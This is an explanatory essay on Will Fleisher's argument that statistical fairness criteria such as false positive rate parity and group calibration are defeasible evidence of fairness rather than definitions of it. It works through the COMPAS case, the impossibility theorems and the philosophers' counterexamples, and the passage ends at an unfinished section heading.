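# Will Fleisher on Statistical Fairness Criteria as Evidence of Unfairness

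## What statistical fairness criteria measure and why they conflict

A statistical fairness criterion requires some statistic of an algorithm's results, such as its false alarm rate, to be the same for different social groups. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Will Fleisher argues that satisfying such a criterion is only defeasible evidence that a system is fair, and violating it is only defeasible evidence that the system is unfair. Evidence is defeasible when further information can cancel or outweigh it. Fleisher also argues that no such criterion is any part of what fairness is.

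Fleisher is an assistant professor of philosophy at Georgetown University who works on epistemology (the theory of knowledge and evidence) and the ethics of AI. He presented the argument as "Evidence of Fairness" at an AI symposium in March 2022, a Milan workshop on machine learning in health that June, and a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in April 2023. The philosophy journal Ergo has since accepted the paper. It is not in the journal's 2025 volume, and Fleisher's 2026 curriculum vitae lists it as forthcoming.

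The paper deals mainly with classification systems, which use recorded facts about people to sort them into categories, such as likely or unlikely to repay a loan, graduate, or commit a crime. Developers usually build these systems with machine learning, which fits a program to past cases, and the result can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. It is fairly easy to measure how well a classifier does its task, but less clear what would make it fair, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out. One common approach is to compare how the system treats different groups, and statistical criteria quantify that comparison.

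### The COMPAS dispute

Much of the debate goes back to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States. Its maker, then named Northpointe and later Equivant, keeps the code secret. The tool uses up to 137 facts about a defendant, taken from a questionnaire and criminal records, to score the risk of recidivism (a further offence) from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Judges receive the score as advice. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 news story that made the tool notorious, American courts use scores of this kind at every stage of a case, starting with setting bond.

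ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method behind the story. The newsroom obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, kept those the county had scored before trial, and matched them with later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism and treated any score above "low" as a prediction of recidivism. Its comparison of error rates covered 7,214 people with two full years of records.

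Overall accuracy was similar: on ProPublica's counts, the prediction was right for 64% of black defendants and 67% of white ones. The errors ran in opposite directions. Of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had given 805 a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 44.85%. For white defendants the count was 349 of 1,488, or 23.45%. Among people who did have a new arrest, the tool had rated 47.72% of the white defendants low risk and only 27.99% of the black ones. Counting only the "high" label as a prediction widened the gap in false positives to three to one, 16% against 5%. (Fleisher describes the cut-off as a score above 5. ProPublica's figures put it at 5 and up.)

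Northpointe answered that ProPublica had chosen the wrong statistic, and that what matters is whether a given score indicates the same risk for a black defendant as for a white one. For this reply, Fleisher cites *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a 2016 rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp. They did not work at Northpointe, but at a university, a criminal justice institute and the administrative office of the federal courts.

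ProPublica's own counts partly support the reply. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Among those with a low score, the shares were 35% and 29%. So the rearrest rates at each label were roughly the same for both groups, though somewhat higher for black defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the data set had inflated the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the percentages in the previous paragraph, which depend on how many recidivists the sample contains. It barely changes the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people without a new arrest, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains after the correction.

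### Four criteria

Let Y = 1 for people who actually have the predicted property (here, a new arrest) and Y = 0 otherwise. Let Ŷ = 1 when the system classifies a person as positive, or "flags" them, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise. S is the score, and G is the social group, a or b. A group's base rate is P(Y = 1) within the group, the share of its members who have the property.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false positives divided by everyone who lacks the property, FP / (FP + TN), where TN stands for true negatives. False positive rate parity, or FPR parity, requires that it be equal across groups:

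P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

Equalized odds adds the same demand for the false negative rate (FNR), which is FN / (FN + TP), the share of people with the property whom the system misses:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Group calibration starts from the score. Among people with the same score, the same share of each group must have the property:

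P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every score s

Researchers first proposed a stronger version, which also required a score of 7 out of 10 to mean a 70% chance. Fleisher drops this requirement. A score that overstates everyone's risk by the same amount is inaccurate, but it is hard to see why it would be unfair to any one group. Also, many scores are not probabilities.

Demographic parity ignores the outcome and requires only that the system flag the same share of each group:

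P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

COMPAS was far from demographic parity in Broward County. By ProPublica's count, it gave a medium or high score to 59% of black defendants and 35% of white ones.

FPR parity and group calibration can conflict because they divide the same errors by different totals. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 black defendants. They made up 45% of the 1,795 black defendants who had no new arrest, compared with 23% for white defendants. But they made up 37% of the 2,174 black defendants with a medium or high score, compared with 41% for white defendants, so the disparity reverses. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the first comparison, since it gives the chance of being wrongly flagged, while a judge who knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend has reason to care about the second.

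Fleisher gives an example of what can go wrong without group calibration. Suppose a college scores applicants on their likelihood of graduating, and 70% of men with a score of 7 graduate, compared with 60% of women with a 7. An admissions committee that knew this would have a reason to prefer a man with a 7 over a woman with a 7. But training a system for accuracy alone usually produces group calibration, so a calibrated score tends to reproduce whatever disparities the data contain. Some researchers therefore doubt that the criterion detects much.

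### Evaluation, constraint and the word "definition"

People put these criteria to work in two ways, and Fleisher's diagnosis depends on separating them.

An auditor uses a criterion to evaluate a finished system, often one whose inner workings are secret. The standard case is ProPublica's examination of COMPAS. As Fleisher reconstructs it, ProPublica infers that COMPAS is unfair from the fact that it violates FPR parity. This inference is valid only if FPR parity is a necessary condition of fairness, meaning that every fair system must satisfy it. ProPublica does not state this premise in its account of its method, so Fleisher adds it to make the inference valid. Several other philosophers in the debate, including Brian Hedden and Robert Long, also discuss the criteria as candidates for necessary conditions.

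A developer uses a fairness criterion as a constraint on training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to minimize its loss, a measure of how badly it does on the training data. With a fairness constraint, the developer looks for the lowest loss among only the parameter settings that satisfy the criterion. To conclude that the resulting system is fair, the developer must take the criterion to be a sufficient condition for fairness, meaning that any system that satisfies it is fair.

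Philosophers use "definition" to mean a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. If FPR parity were the definition of fairness in this sense, auditors and developers would both be right to use it as they do. Fleisher thinks this explains why computer scientists often call the criteria "definitions of fairness".

Fleisher's reconstruction describes a somewhat stricter use of the criteria than practice requires. A developer can impose a constraint in the hope of improving a system without assuming that it guarantees anything, and an auditor can treat a violation as a reason to look further. These cautious users already treat the criteria much as Fleisher recommends, so they are hardly a counterexample to his advice. His reconstruction fits people who treat a violation as conclusive evidence of unfairness.

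Many criteria have also been proposed as definitions of fairness. Fleisher cites one survey that identifies eleven group criteria, another that considers twenty, and a 2018 tutorial by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that lists twenty-one. Narayanan has since come to doubt their worth more than Fleisher does. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a vague connection with what happens to people, and that the whole debate over making algorithms fair is misguided.

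### Why the criteria conflict

The table uses invented figures to show the obstacle to settling the COMPAS dispute by demanding both FPR parity and group calibration. Each person in two groups of 1,000 receives a high or low score, and the system flags the high scorers. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers have the property. The groups differ only in how many people receive each score.

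| Illustration (invented figures) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 500, of whom 400 have the property | 200, of whom 160 have the property |
| Low scorers | 500, of whom 100 have the property | 800, of whom 160 have the property |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of high scorers with the property | 80% | 80% |
| Share of low scorers with the property | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 680 = 5.9% |
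| False negative rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 160 of 320 = 50% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |

The score satisfies group calibration exactly but violates FPR parity, equalized odds and demographic parity by wide margins. Nobody has tampered with it, and people with the same score are treated the same regardless of group. The gaps come only from the difference in base rates. Group A has more people with the property, so more of its members score high. The 20% of high scorers who lack the property are therefore a larger number in group A, and they come from a smaller pool of people who lack it, which makes the group's false positive rate higher.

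Changing the system to satisfy one criterion makes it violate the other. To raise group B's false positive rate to 20%, the system could flag 120 of B's low scorers as well. Of those, 96 would lack the property, bringing B's false positives to 136 of the 680 members who lack it. But 320 members of group B would then be flagged, and only 184 of them (57.5%) would have the property, compared with 80% of those flagged in group A, so the flag would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. Sometimes such a change benefits nobody.

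Two proofs, which researchers found independently during the COMPAS dispute, turn the example into a general result. Alexandra Chouldechova's, published in 2017, concerns systems that flag or do not flag. Write p for a group's base rate and v for the share of flagged people who have the property. In a group of n people, the system correctly flags n × p × (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − v) / v incorrect ones. Dividing the incorrect flags by the n × (1 − p) people who lack the property gives

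FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who are flagged correctly) and the same false negative rate, but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. All three measures can match only if the base rates are equal or the positive predictive value is 1, which means that the system never flags anyone wrongly.

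Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in 2016 for risk scores that express probabilities. Their criteria were calibration within each group and two kinds of balance: people who have the predicted property should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should people who lack it. All three can hold at once only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. Neither condition held in Broward County, where 51% of black and 39% of white defendants were arrested again, on ProPublica's uncorrected counts, and the tool was wrong more than a third of the time.

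Fleisher states the result more strongly than either theorem does, writing that group calibration and FPR parity can never both hold when base rates differ. This is true with only two scores, unless there are no false positives, but it can fail with three. Suppose there is also a medium score, at which half the people in either group have the property, and the system flags both medium and high scorers. One group of 1,000 people has 325 high, 100 medium and 575 low scores, and another has 150, 200 and 650. The base rates are 42.5% and 35%, but the score is calibrated at all three levels and the false positive rate is 20% in both groups. The false negative rates still differ, at 27% and 37%.

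The mistake has limited consequences. Whether the false positive rates in that example match depends on the cut-off, and if the system flags only high scorers, they become 11% and 5%. A developer who wants both FPR parity and calibration would need a lucky distribution of scores, and could not count on having one again in the next year's data. Still, the theorems rule out combining calibration with equal rates of both kinds of error, and FPR parity requires equal rates of only one.

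If a system can ever be fair when base rates differ, the theorems imply that calibration and equality in both kinds of error cannot all be necessary for fairness, and that they cannot together define a single concept of it. Fleisher draws both conclusions. But one of the criteria could still be necessary, as defenders of group calibration believe. The theorems also allow each criterion to be sufficient, since there might be two incompatible ways of being fair.

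Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, modifies the criteria on both sides of the COMPAS dispute so that they are easier to satisfy together. The modified criteria use matching, a statistical technique that compares members of two groups only with counterparts who resemble them in other relevant respects. Matching can remove the difference in base rates that the impossibility theorems depend on.

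Fleisher replies in a footnote that matching resembles individual fairness, the requirement that a system treat similar people similarly, and inherits some of its difficulties, which he has described elsewhere. He also objects that matching depends on idealizing assumptions that real cases often fail to meet, and that a system can satisfy the modified criteria and still be unfair. He adds that the evidence account could accommodate Beigang's criteria in many circumstances. These points do not show that the reconciliation fails mathematically. If it succeeds, the impossibility theorems no longer give a reason against treating the modified criteria as conditions of fairness, and Fleisher's case against doing so has to rest on the counterexamples.

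## Cases against treating the criteria as conditions of fairness

One fair system that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. Real systems rarely work as counterexamples because people disagree about whether they are fair, so philosophers invent simpler ones. The best-known example is in Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021).

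### People, coins and rooms

Everyone in a population receives a biased coin at random and then goes, again at random, to room A or room B. Each coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates.

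| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12, of whom 9 get heads | 10, of whom 6 get heads |
| Predicted tails | 8, of whom 1 gets heads | 10, of whom 4 get heads |
| Base rate | 10 of 20 = 50% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm violates FPR parity, equalized odds and demographic parity. The impossibility theorems do not explain these violations, since the base rates are equal. The violations occur because room A has more clear cases, while all the coins in room B have biases close to 0.5, where mistakes are more common. Hedden asks whether an algorithm is unfair to individuals in virtue of their group membership, and this one ignores which room people are in. No other algorithm could be expected to predict better. He concludes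 that of the eleven criteria he examines, only calibration can still be a necessary condition of fairness.

Calibration has to hold here because each coin's score is its true chance of landing heads, whichever room it is in. But these numbers don't test Fleisher's weak version of calibration, because no score occurs in both rooms.

Eleonora Viganò and three co-authors object that people are not coins. Hertweck (2023), summarizing their paper in *People are not coins*, explains that the algorithm needs data about only one coin to predict how that coin will land. Machine learning predicts what a person will do from data about many other people, because one person never supplies enough. They accept Hedden's argument but think it leaves open whether the criteria are necessary for fairness in most systems now in use.

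Fleisher repairs the case in a footnote. Suppose a factory makes the coins in runs, all the coins in a run have the same bias, and the labels come from the past behaviour of other coins in the run. The prediction about one person's coin now depends on other coins. It can also have serious consequences if society uses the system to distribute a scarce good that it has decided to allocate by lottery. The error rates still differ between the rooms, and the system seems as fair as before. Hedden gives a similar example, in which the people covered by any well-calibrated prediction of reoffending or loan default are sorted into two rooms at random.

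Neither version answers an objection from Loi, Herlitz and Heidari's *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (2023). The rooms are not socially salient groups, so the case is compatible with the view that no fair algorithm can violate equalized odds between races or sexes. Hedden admits that rooms differ from races in this way, and replies that one counterexample is enough. One counterexample does refute a criterion that applies to every possible grouping, but people who defend FPR parity usually have race or sex in mind, and the coins do not refute a criterion restricted to such groups. To refute the restricted criterion, Fleisher needs cases about real social groups, and most of his other cases are about such groups.

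### Is calibration necessary?

Hedden favours calibration because without it, the same score means different things for different groups, as in Fleisher's example of graduation scores. Fleisher offers a counterexample. A city is deciding which houses need lead paint removed, and black homeowners are more likely to have it. Missing a contaminated house could poison a child, while removal is relatively cheap, so the system gives every house the maximum score of 10.

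Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of black-owned houses and 10% of white-owned houses contain lead paint. A score of 10 then indicates a 30% risk for one group and a 10% risk for the other, which violates group calibration. Fleisher argues that nobody has a reasonable complaint. Because the system flags every house, both groups have a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero, so it satisfies the criteria that the coin algorithm violates.

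Whether this refutes Hedden depends on whether the 10 is a prediction or a decision. In *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* (2022), Beigang separates the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of a decision based on it. As a prediction, the 10 is useless because it does not distinguish between houses. The decision to treat every house is what seems fair. The city could have reached the same decision with a calibrated score, by estimating each house's risk and treating every house above, say, 1%. Hedden's claim is about predictions, so he can accept that the decision is fair and still hold that a fair prediction must be calibrated.

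Fleisher rejects this way of dividing the question because he thinks that whether a system is unfair always depends on the social setting in which people use it. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, go further, holding that fairness concerns the consequences of decisions, not predictions. The lead case succeeds on either view, and also against an auditor who sees only a system's final output and treats any failure of calibration as proof of unfairness.

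Fleisher's second case starts from a college that discriminates. Its scores for likelihood of graduating are skewed, so a black applicant with a 7 is more likely to graduate than a white applicant with the same score. This is unfair and violates calibration. Another college raises black applicants' scores to promote diversity and redress past injustice, so a black applicant with a 7 is less likely to graduate than a white applicant with the same score. This also violates calibration, but Fleisher judges the system fair. He grants that the fairness of affirmative action is controversial and says he is assuming it. Readers who share this assumption could still prefer to keep the scores calibrated and set different admission thresholds, an option Hedden mentions for risk scores.

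Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* gives a case that avoids both problems. Of 500 men and 500 women who apply for a job, 180 men and 20 women are qualified, because past discrimination kept women from gaining experience. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones, whatever their sex. It deems 194 men qualified, of whom 162 (84%) are, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27%) are. The committee's verdict therefore indicates a different probability of being qualified for men than for women, although changing the sex on an application would not change the verdict.

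Lippert-Rasmussen sees no reason of fairness to correct this, for instance by hiring a larger share of the approved men than of the approved women. Hedden might disagree. He discusses a variant of the coin case in which a score can be calibrated only if it takes account of the room, and says he would rather give up the requirement to ignore group membership than give up calibration. Applied to the job market, that would mean marking women down for being women. If treating calibration as necessary for fairness requires this, that is a serious objection to doing so.

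### Drivers, and people in many groups

The philosopher Benjamin Eva devised another case against calibration. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) reproduces his figures, given here as percentages. In his example, an algorithm scores drivers' risk from their credit rating alone, and the four groups are the same size.

| Drivers | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
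| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

A score of 5% corresponds to a higher risk for young drivers than for old ones, and a score of 10% to a lower risk. Eva thinks the algorithm is fair to both age groups because these errors cancel out. Both groups have the same average score, 7.5%, and the same average risk, 3.75%.

Fleisher instead summarizes the case as one where calibration fails only between the four subgroups and a score still means the same thing for young and old drivers. Eva's figures show that a score means different things for the two age groups, so calibration fails for the protected groups themselves. This makes the case more relevant but the verdict less secure. Hu doubts that the algorithm is fair. Credit ratings predict nothing about young drivers, yet a young driver with bad credit gets twice the score of one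 with good credit. The algorithm also wrongly rates an old driver with good credit as no safer than a young one, and that driver gains nothing from its leniency towards old drivers with bad credit.

Hu's main argument is against the usual reason for valuing calibration, that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for members of different groups. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Of white people with an 8, 80% have the predicted property, as do 80% of black people with an 8, so the score is calibrated by race. It is also calibrated by age, but not by sex, since 92.5% of men with an 8 have the property, compared with 67.5% of women. Among white women of 20 with an 8, the share is 70%.

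So Emily's score could indicate a probability of 80%, 67.5% or 70%, depending on which group we put her in. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. We can use calibration by race to interpret her score only if race is the right way to group people, and nobody has argued that it is. Calibrating for more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group. If a predictor makes any mistakes, we can define a group that consists of the people it gets wrong.

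A defender of calibration could claim only that it is fair to groups on average, but Hu finds this "cold comfort" to the individuals whom the system scores. She gives no example of a fair system that violates calibration, so she does not prove that calibration is unnecessary, and she allows that it may have some other justification. Her argument still weakens the case for treating calibration as the one exception among the criteria, and she thinks the same problem affects other group criteria.

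### Base rate tracking

Eva proposes a different necessary condition, base rate tracking. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. With scores from 0 to 1, and E for the average, this amounts to

E(S | G = a) − P(Y = 1 | G = a) = E(S | G = b) − P(Y = 1 | G = b)

Under this criterion, an algorithm may treat one group as riskier than another only to the extent that the first group really is riskier. The driver algorithm passes because its average score exceeds the average risk by 3.75 percentage points in both age groups.

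Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than the strong version of calibration, but still conflicts with equalized odds unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Stewart (2024) points out in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* that the coin case cannot count against base rate tracking, because strong calibration implies it.

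Fleisher thinks the lead case violates base rate tracking, because every house has the same score, so the difference between the average scores is zero, although the base rates differ. He adds that a college could practise affirmative action in a way that violates the criterion, and cites a case from the philosopher David Grant in which a lender's algorithm overestimates the risk of default for some black applicants, but only for applicants safe enough to get their loans anyway. Here too the verdict depends on whether predictions can be unfair in themselves. Someone who thinks they can will say that Grant's algorithm is biased even though it does no harm.

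### Satisfying a criterion without being fair

Other cases show that the criteria are not sufficient for fairness. In one of Eva's cases, a bank bases its credit scores only on applicants' zip codes. Within each zip code, black and white applicants default at similar rates, so the score is calibrated. But black applicants live mostly in poorer areas, and the bank chose this method to turn them away. This is redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages to black people on the basis of where they live. The score can still be calibrated because calibration does not require the bank to use information that would distinguish reliable borrowers from their neighbours.

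Fleisher's own example is a college whose applicants are 80% white and 20% black. Its system accurately predicts which white applicants will graduate, but picks black applicants at random. If the college admits 40% of each group, it satisfies demographic parity. (Fleisher writes that it admits the same number from each group, but the criterion requires the same share.) But the system is plainly unfair to strong black applicants, because it ignores their records.

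He extends the example to FPR parity by supposing that the randomly chosen students happen to graduate at about the same rate as the white students. Hedden would not count this as parity, since he defines the criteria by expected rates to exclude luck. But the example also works without luck. Suppose the system wrongly admits 10% of the white applicants who would not graduate. If it admits a random 10% of black applicants, then on average it will admit 10% of those who would not graduate, which satisfies FPR parity, and reject 90% of those who would.

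These cases count only against people who treat a criterion as sufficient for fairness. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) make this point in *Spanning in and Spacing out?* to defend a criterion that they propose only as a necessary condition. Hedden himself doubts that calibration is sufficient. Fleisher is arguing against developers who assume that a system is fair once it satisfies their constraint. He also names the philosopher Beigang, who explicitly treats fairness criteria as sufficient for avoiding unfair discrimination.

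### When a flag brings a benefit

Fleisher uses Clinton Castro's case of a system that resembles COMPAS, except that the people it flags as high-risk receive vouchers for free anger-management counselling. The system predicts which defendants will commit a violent offence while on bail, and men are much more likely to commit such offences. It is calibrated and fairly accurate, but it wrongly flags a larger share of peaceful men than of peaceful women. This violates FPR parity between two socially salient groups, yet the system seems fair, since there are good reasons to reach more men and so protect more women.

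In Castro's second version, the system applies a lower standard for flagging women as high risk, so that their false positive rate matches men's. Castro objects that this burdens some women to make up for men's bad behaviour, and Fleisher takes the case to show that FPR parity is not sufficient for fairness. The objection makes sense only if being flagged now harms the women, for example by leading to their detention before trial. If a flag still brought a free voucher, the lower standard would benefit them. The right verdict on the same statistics can therefore depend on what a flag leads to.

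### Contextualism

Perhaps, then, FPR parity is a condition of fairness where a flag means detention, but not where it means counselling. More generally, contextualists hold that each criterion is a condition of fairness in some contexts but not others. Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, turn this view into a step-by-step procedure for developers, in which a moral assessment of the context determines which criterion applies. Contextualists can also accept the impossibility theorems, since they need not require incompatible criteria to hold in the same context.

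Fleisher considers the theory of Loi and colleagues one of the most plausible versions. Their principle, fair equality of chances, has three elements. U is the advantage or disadvantage that a procedure distributes. J, the "justifier", is whatever makes it right for some people to get more than others, such as need, effort or responsibility. G is membership of a socially salient group. Loi and colleagues' conference summary, *Fair Equality of Chances*, states the principle in one line: people with equal J must have the same expectations of U, whatever their G. In symbols,

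E(U | J = j, G = a) = E(U | J = j, G = b), for every j

What J and U stand for depends on the context. If having the predicted property (Y) is the justifier and a favourable decision is the advantage, the principle becomes equalized odds. If the decision is the justifier and Y is the advantage, it becomes a form of group calibration for yes-or-no decisions. Loi and colleagues accept that often neither description will fit, in which case neither criterion is a condition of fairness.

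Their main case for equalized odds, which Fleisher takes from the 2019 preprint of *Fair Equality of Chances for Prediction-based Decisions*, concerns cash aid that helps children stay in school. A classifier predicts which students will drop out without help, and those students receive money. Need is the justifier and the money is the advantage. A false positive is a student who gets aid without needing it, and a false negative is a student who needs aid and does not get it. Equalized odds requires both rates to be the same for black and white students. (Fleisher describes a false positive as a student who gets aid and still drops out. That is not the standard meaning, but his argument works with either.)

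Fleisher offers two preliminary objections to contextualism. First, it implies that there are several kinds of fairness, and the motive for saying so is to rescue statistical criteria that failed as general conditions. He thinks such a large moral claim needs independent moral support. This objection has little force against Loi and colleagues, who derive the criteria from a single principle, and Fleisher concedes that their version avoids some of the problem.

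Fleisher's second objection is that there are counterexamples even within the same context. Suppose the school also wants to redress past wrongs, so it directs its aid especially to black students. More black students who do not need the money then receive it, which raises their false positive rate above that of white students. This violates equalized odds, but Fleisher judges the programme entirely fair.

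A contextualist can reply that the school's new aim has changed the context. Fleisher answers that he has kept the advantage, the justifying features and the groups the same, and that these are all that Loi and colleagues use to define a context. He adds that the more finely contextualists divide contexts to fit their intuitions, the more ad hoc their view becomes.

However, the justifying features have probably not stayed the same. If past wrongs make it right to give black students more aid, then need is no longer the only justifier, and by the theory's own definition the context has changed. If they do not make it right, it is hard to see why the programme is fair. But this reply also raises a problem for the contextualist. If every black student counts as having suffered these wrongs and no white student does, then no black student has the same J as any white student. The principle then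 does not apply to any pair of black and white students, so it places no limit on how the school divides the money between the two groups.

Fleisher suggests two more counterexamples in the same setting, but neither works as he describes it. One is a school that gives aid to every student. It satisfies equalized odds because both groups have a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero. The other case has disparities between subgroups but none between black and white students. If race is the grouping that matters in this context, that case also satisfies the criterion.

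Castro's voucher case may be a better example for Fleisher. The system in it also distributes a benefit according to predicted need, so fair equality of chances seems to require equalized odds between men and women, yet the system seems fair without it. Loi and colleagues could answer that protecting the public, rather than need, justifies giving out the vouchers.

Contextualists can therefore resist these cases, provided they know what justifies the distribution. But an auditor who finds unequal error rates in the aid programme may not know that the school is trying to redress past wrongs. Fleisher argues that the disparity is evidence of unfairness until the auditor learns this.

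## How a criterion can be evidence without being a condition

Fleisher's evidence account explains why learning the school's aim should change the auditor's mind. He argues that violating a "genuine" fairness criterion is defeasible evidence that a system is unfair, and satisfying one is defeasible evidence that it is fair. He adds the word "potentially" because whether a violation counts as evidence in a given case, and how strongly, depends on the setting and on what the evaluators already know.

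Taken alone, this claim is weak, because Fleisher does not define "genuine" and almost any statistic is potentially evidence of something. The account gets its content from three assumptions about evidence, which he thinks most theories of evidence accept, and from how he applies them. First, evidence depends on background knowledge, so the same fact can support a conclusion for one person and not for another. Second, evidence is defeasible. Third, how much evidence E supports a hypothesis H depends on how probable E is if H is true.

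Fleisher's example is a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon. The prints are evidence that the suspect is the murderer, but they are neither necessary for guilt, since the murderer could have worn gloves, nor sufficient, since someone could have stolen the suspect's weapon to frame them. Detectives still have good reason to look for fingerprints. In the same way, violating FPR parity can be evidence of unfairness even though some fair systems violate it.

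Counterexamples would weaken the evidence if they were common in practice. Fleisher stresses that they are easy to invent, which helps his case against contextualism. But we can't infer much about how many fair systems with unequal error rates are in use from how easily philosophers can invent them.

### How much a gap should change our minds

A calculation with invented figures, which is not in Fleisher's paper, shows what matters. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 systems are unfair, so that before looking at its results we give any one of them a probability of 0.2 of being unfair. An unfair system has a probability of 0.6 of showing a gap in false positive rates, and a fair system has a probability of 0.05. By Bayes's theorem,

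P(unfair | gap) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75

On average, 120 unfair systems and 40 fair ones will show a gap, so three quarters of the systems with a gap are unfair. But if fair systems also had a 0.6 probability of showing a gap, the probability that a system with a gap is unfair would be 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.2, the same as before the gap was found.

The comparison therefore needs both the probability of the evidence if the system is fair and its probability if the system is unfair. In his third assumption, Fleisher mentions only the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and when he discusses cases he mostly asks what results a fair system would produce. But a gap that would be surprising in a fair system is evidence of unfairness only if it would be less surprising in an unfair one.

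In the same example, 80 of the 840 systems without a gap are unfair, so finding no gap lowers the probability of unfairness from 20% to 9.5%. Whenever a violation raises the probability of unfairness, satisfying the criterion must lower it, but the two effects can differ greatly in strength. Here a gap is 12 times as likely in an unfair system as in a fair one, while the absence of a gap is only about 2.4 times as likely in a fair system as in an unfair one.

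Parity can also arise for bad reasons. In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) imagine a jury that convicts black defendants more readily than white ones. The prosecutors are biased too, and bring weak cases against black people but only strong ones against white people. Many black defendants are then so clearly innocent that even this jury acquits them, so the share of innocent defendants it convicts can be the same for both races. Someone who learned how the prosecutors chose their cases would stop treating the equal rates as evidence of a fair trial.

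Fingerprint examiners can test their methods on prints whose source they know, but there is no agreed list of fair and unfair systems from which to estimate how often each kind shows a gap. The probabilities of a gap therefore have to come from moral judgement and knowledge of the setting. People who disagree about what fairness requires will often disagree about these probabilities too, so the evidence account turns part of the dispute over definitions of fairness into a dispute over probabilities.

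### Two kinds of defeat

The impossibility theorems are much less of a problem for the evidence account than for the view that all the criteria are necessary conditions, because pieces of evidence often conflict. Fleisher uses two familiar ideas from epistemology to explain how this can happen.

An undercutting defeater shows that apparent evidence does not bear on the question. Learning that some paint is not crimson is weak evidence that it is not red, because it rules out one way of being red. Once we learn that the paint is scarlet, the fact that it is not crimson is no longer evidence that it is not red.

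Fleisher applies this to a credit score that borrowers use to judge whether they can afford a loan. For that purpose, the score should be equally informative for black and white users, so we would expect a fair score to satisfy group calibration, and a failure would be a reason to investigate. If we also know that the two groups repay loans at different rates, the theorems lead us to expect a gap in false positive rates even if the score is fair, so finding one is no evidence of unfairness. In the calculation above, knowing the base rates raises the probability of a gap in a fair system from 0.05 to near its probability in an unfair one.

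A rebutting defeater leaves the first piece of evidence intact and outweighs it. Lisa's coat on the rack is some evidence that she is in the office, but if a trustworthy colleague says she is out today, that is much stronger evidence that she is not.

Fleisher thinks COMPAS has this structure. Its calibration is some evidence of fairness. But pre-trial risk assessment affects who bears the burden of unnecessary imprisonment, and he would expect a fair criminal justice system to produce roughly equal false positive rates for black and white defendants, so the gap between COMPAS's rates is evidence of unfairness. He considers the demands of justice that support equal false positive rates much more important here than those that support calibration, and concludes that one might judge the evidence from calibration to be overridden.

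This argument has two weak points. Fleisher takes the gap to indicate that a larger share of black defendants are held despite posing no high risk, but ProPublica's false positive rates are based on scores, not detentions, and judges can depart from a score. He also infers the strength of the evidence from the importance of the consideration, but the colleague's word outweighs the coat because it is more reliable, not because more is at stake. A better reason to give calibration little weight is that training for accuracy alone usually produces it, so many unfair systems will be calibrated too.

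### The algorithm or the society around it

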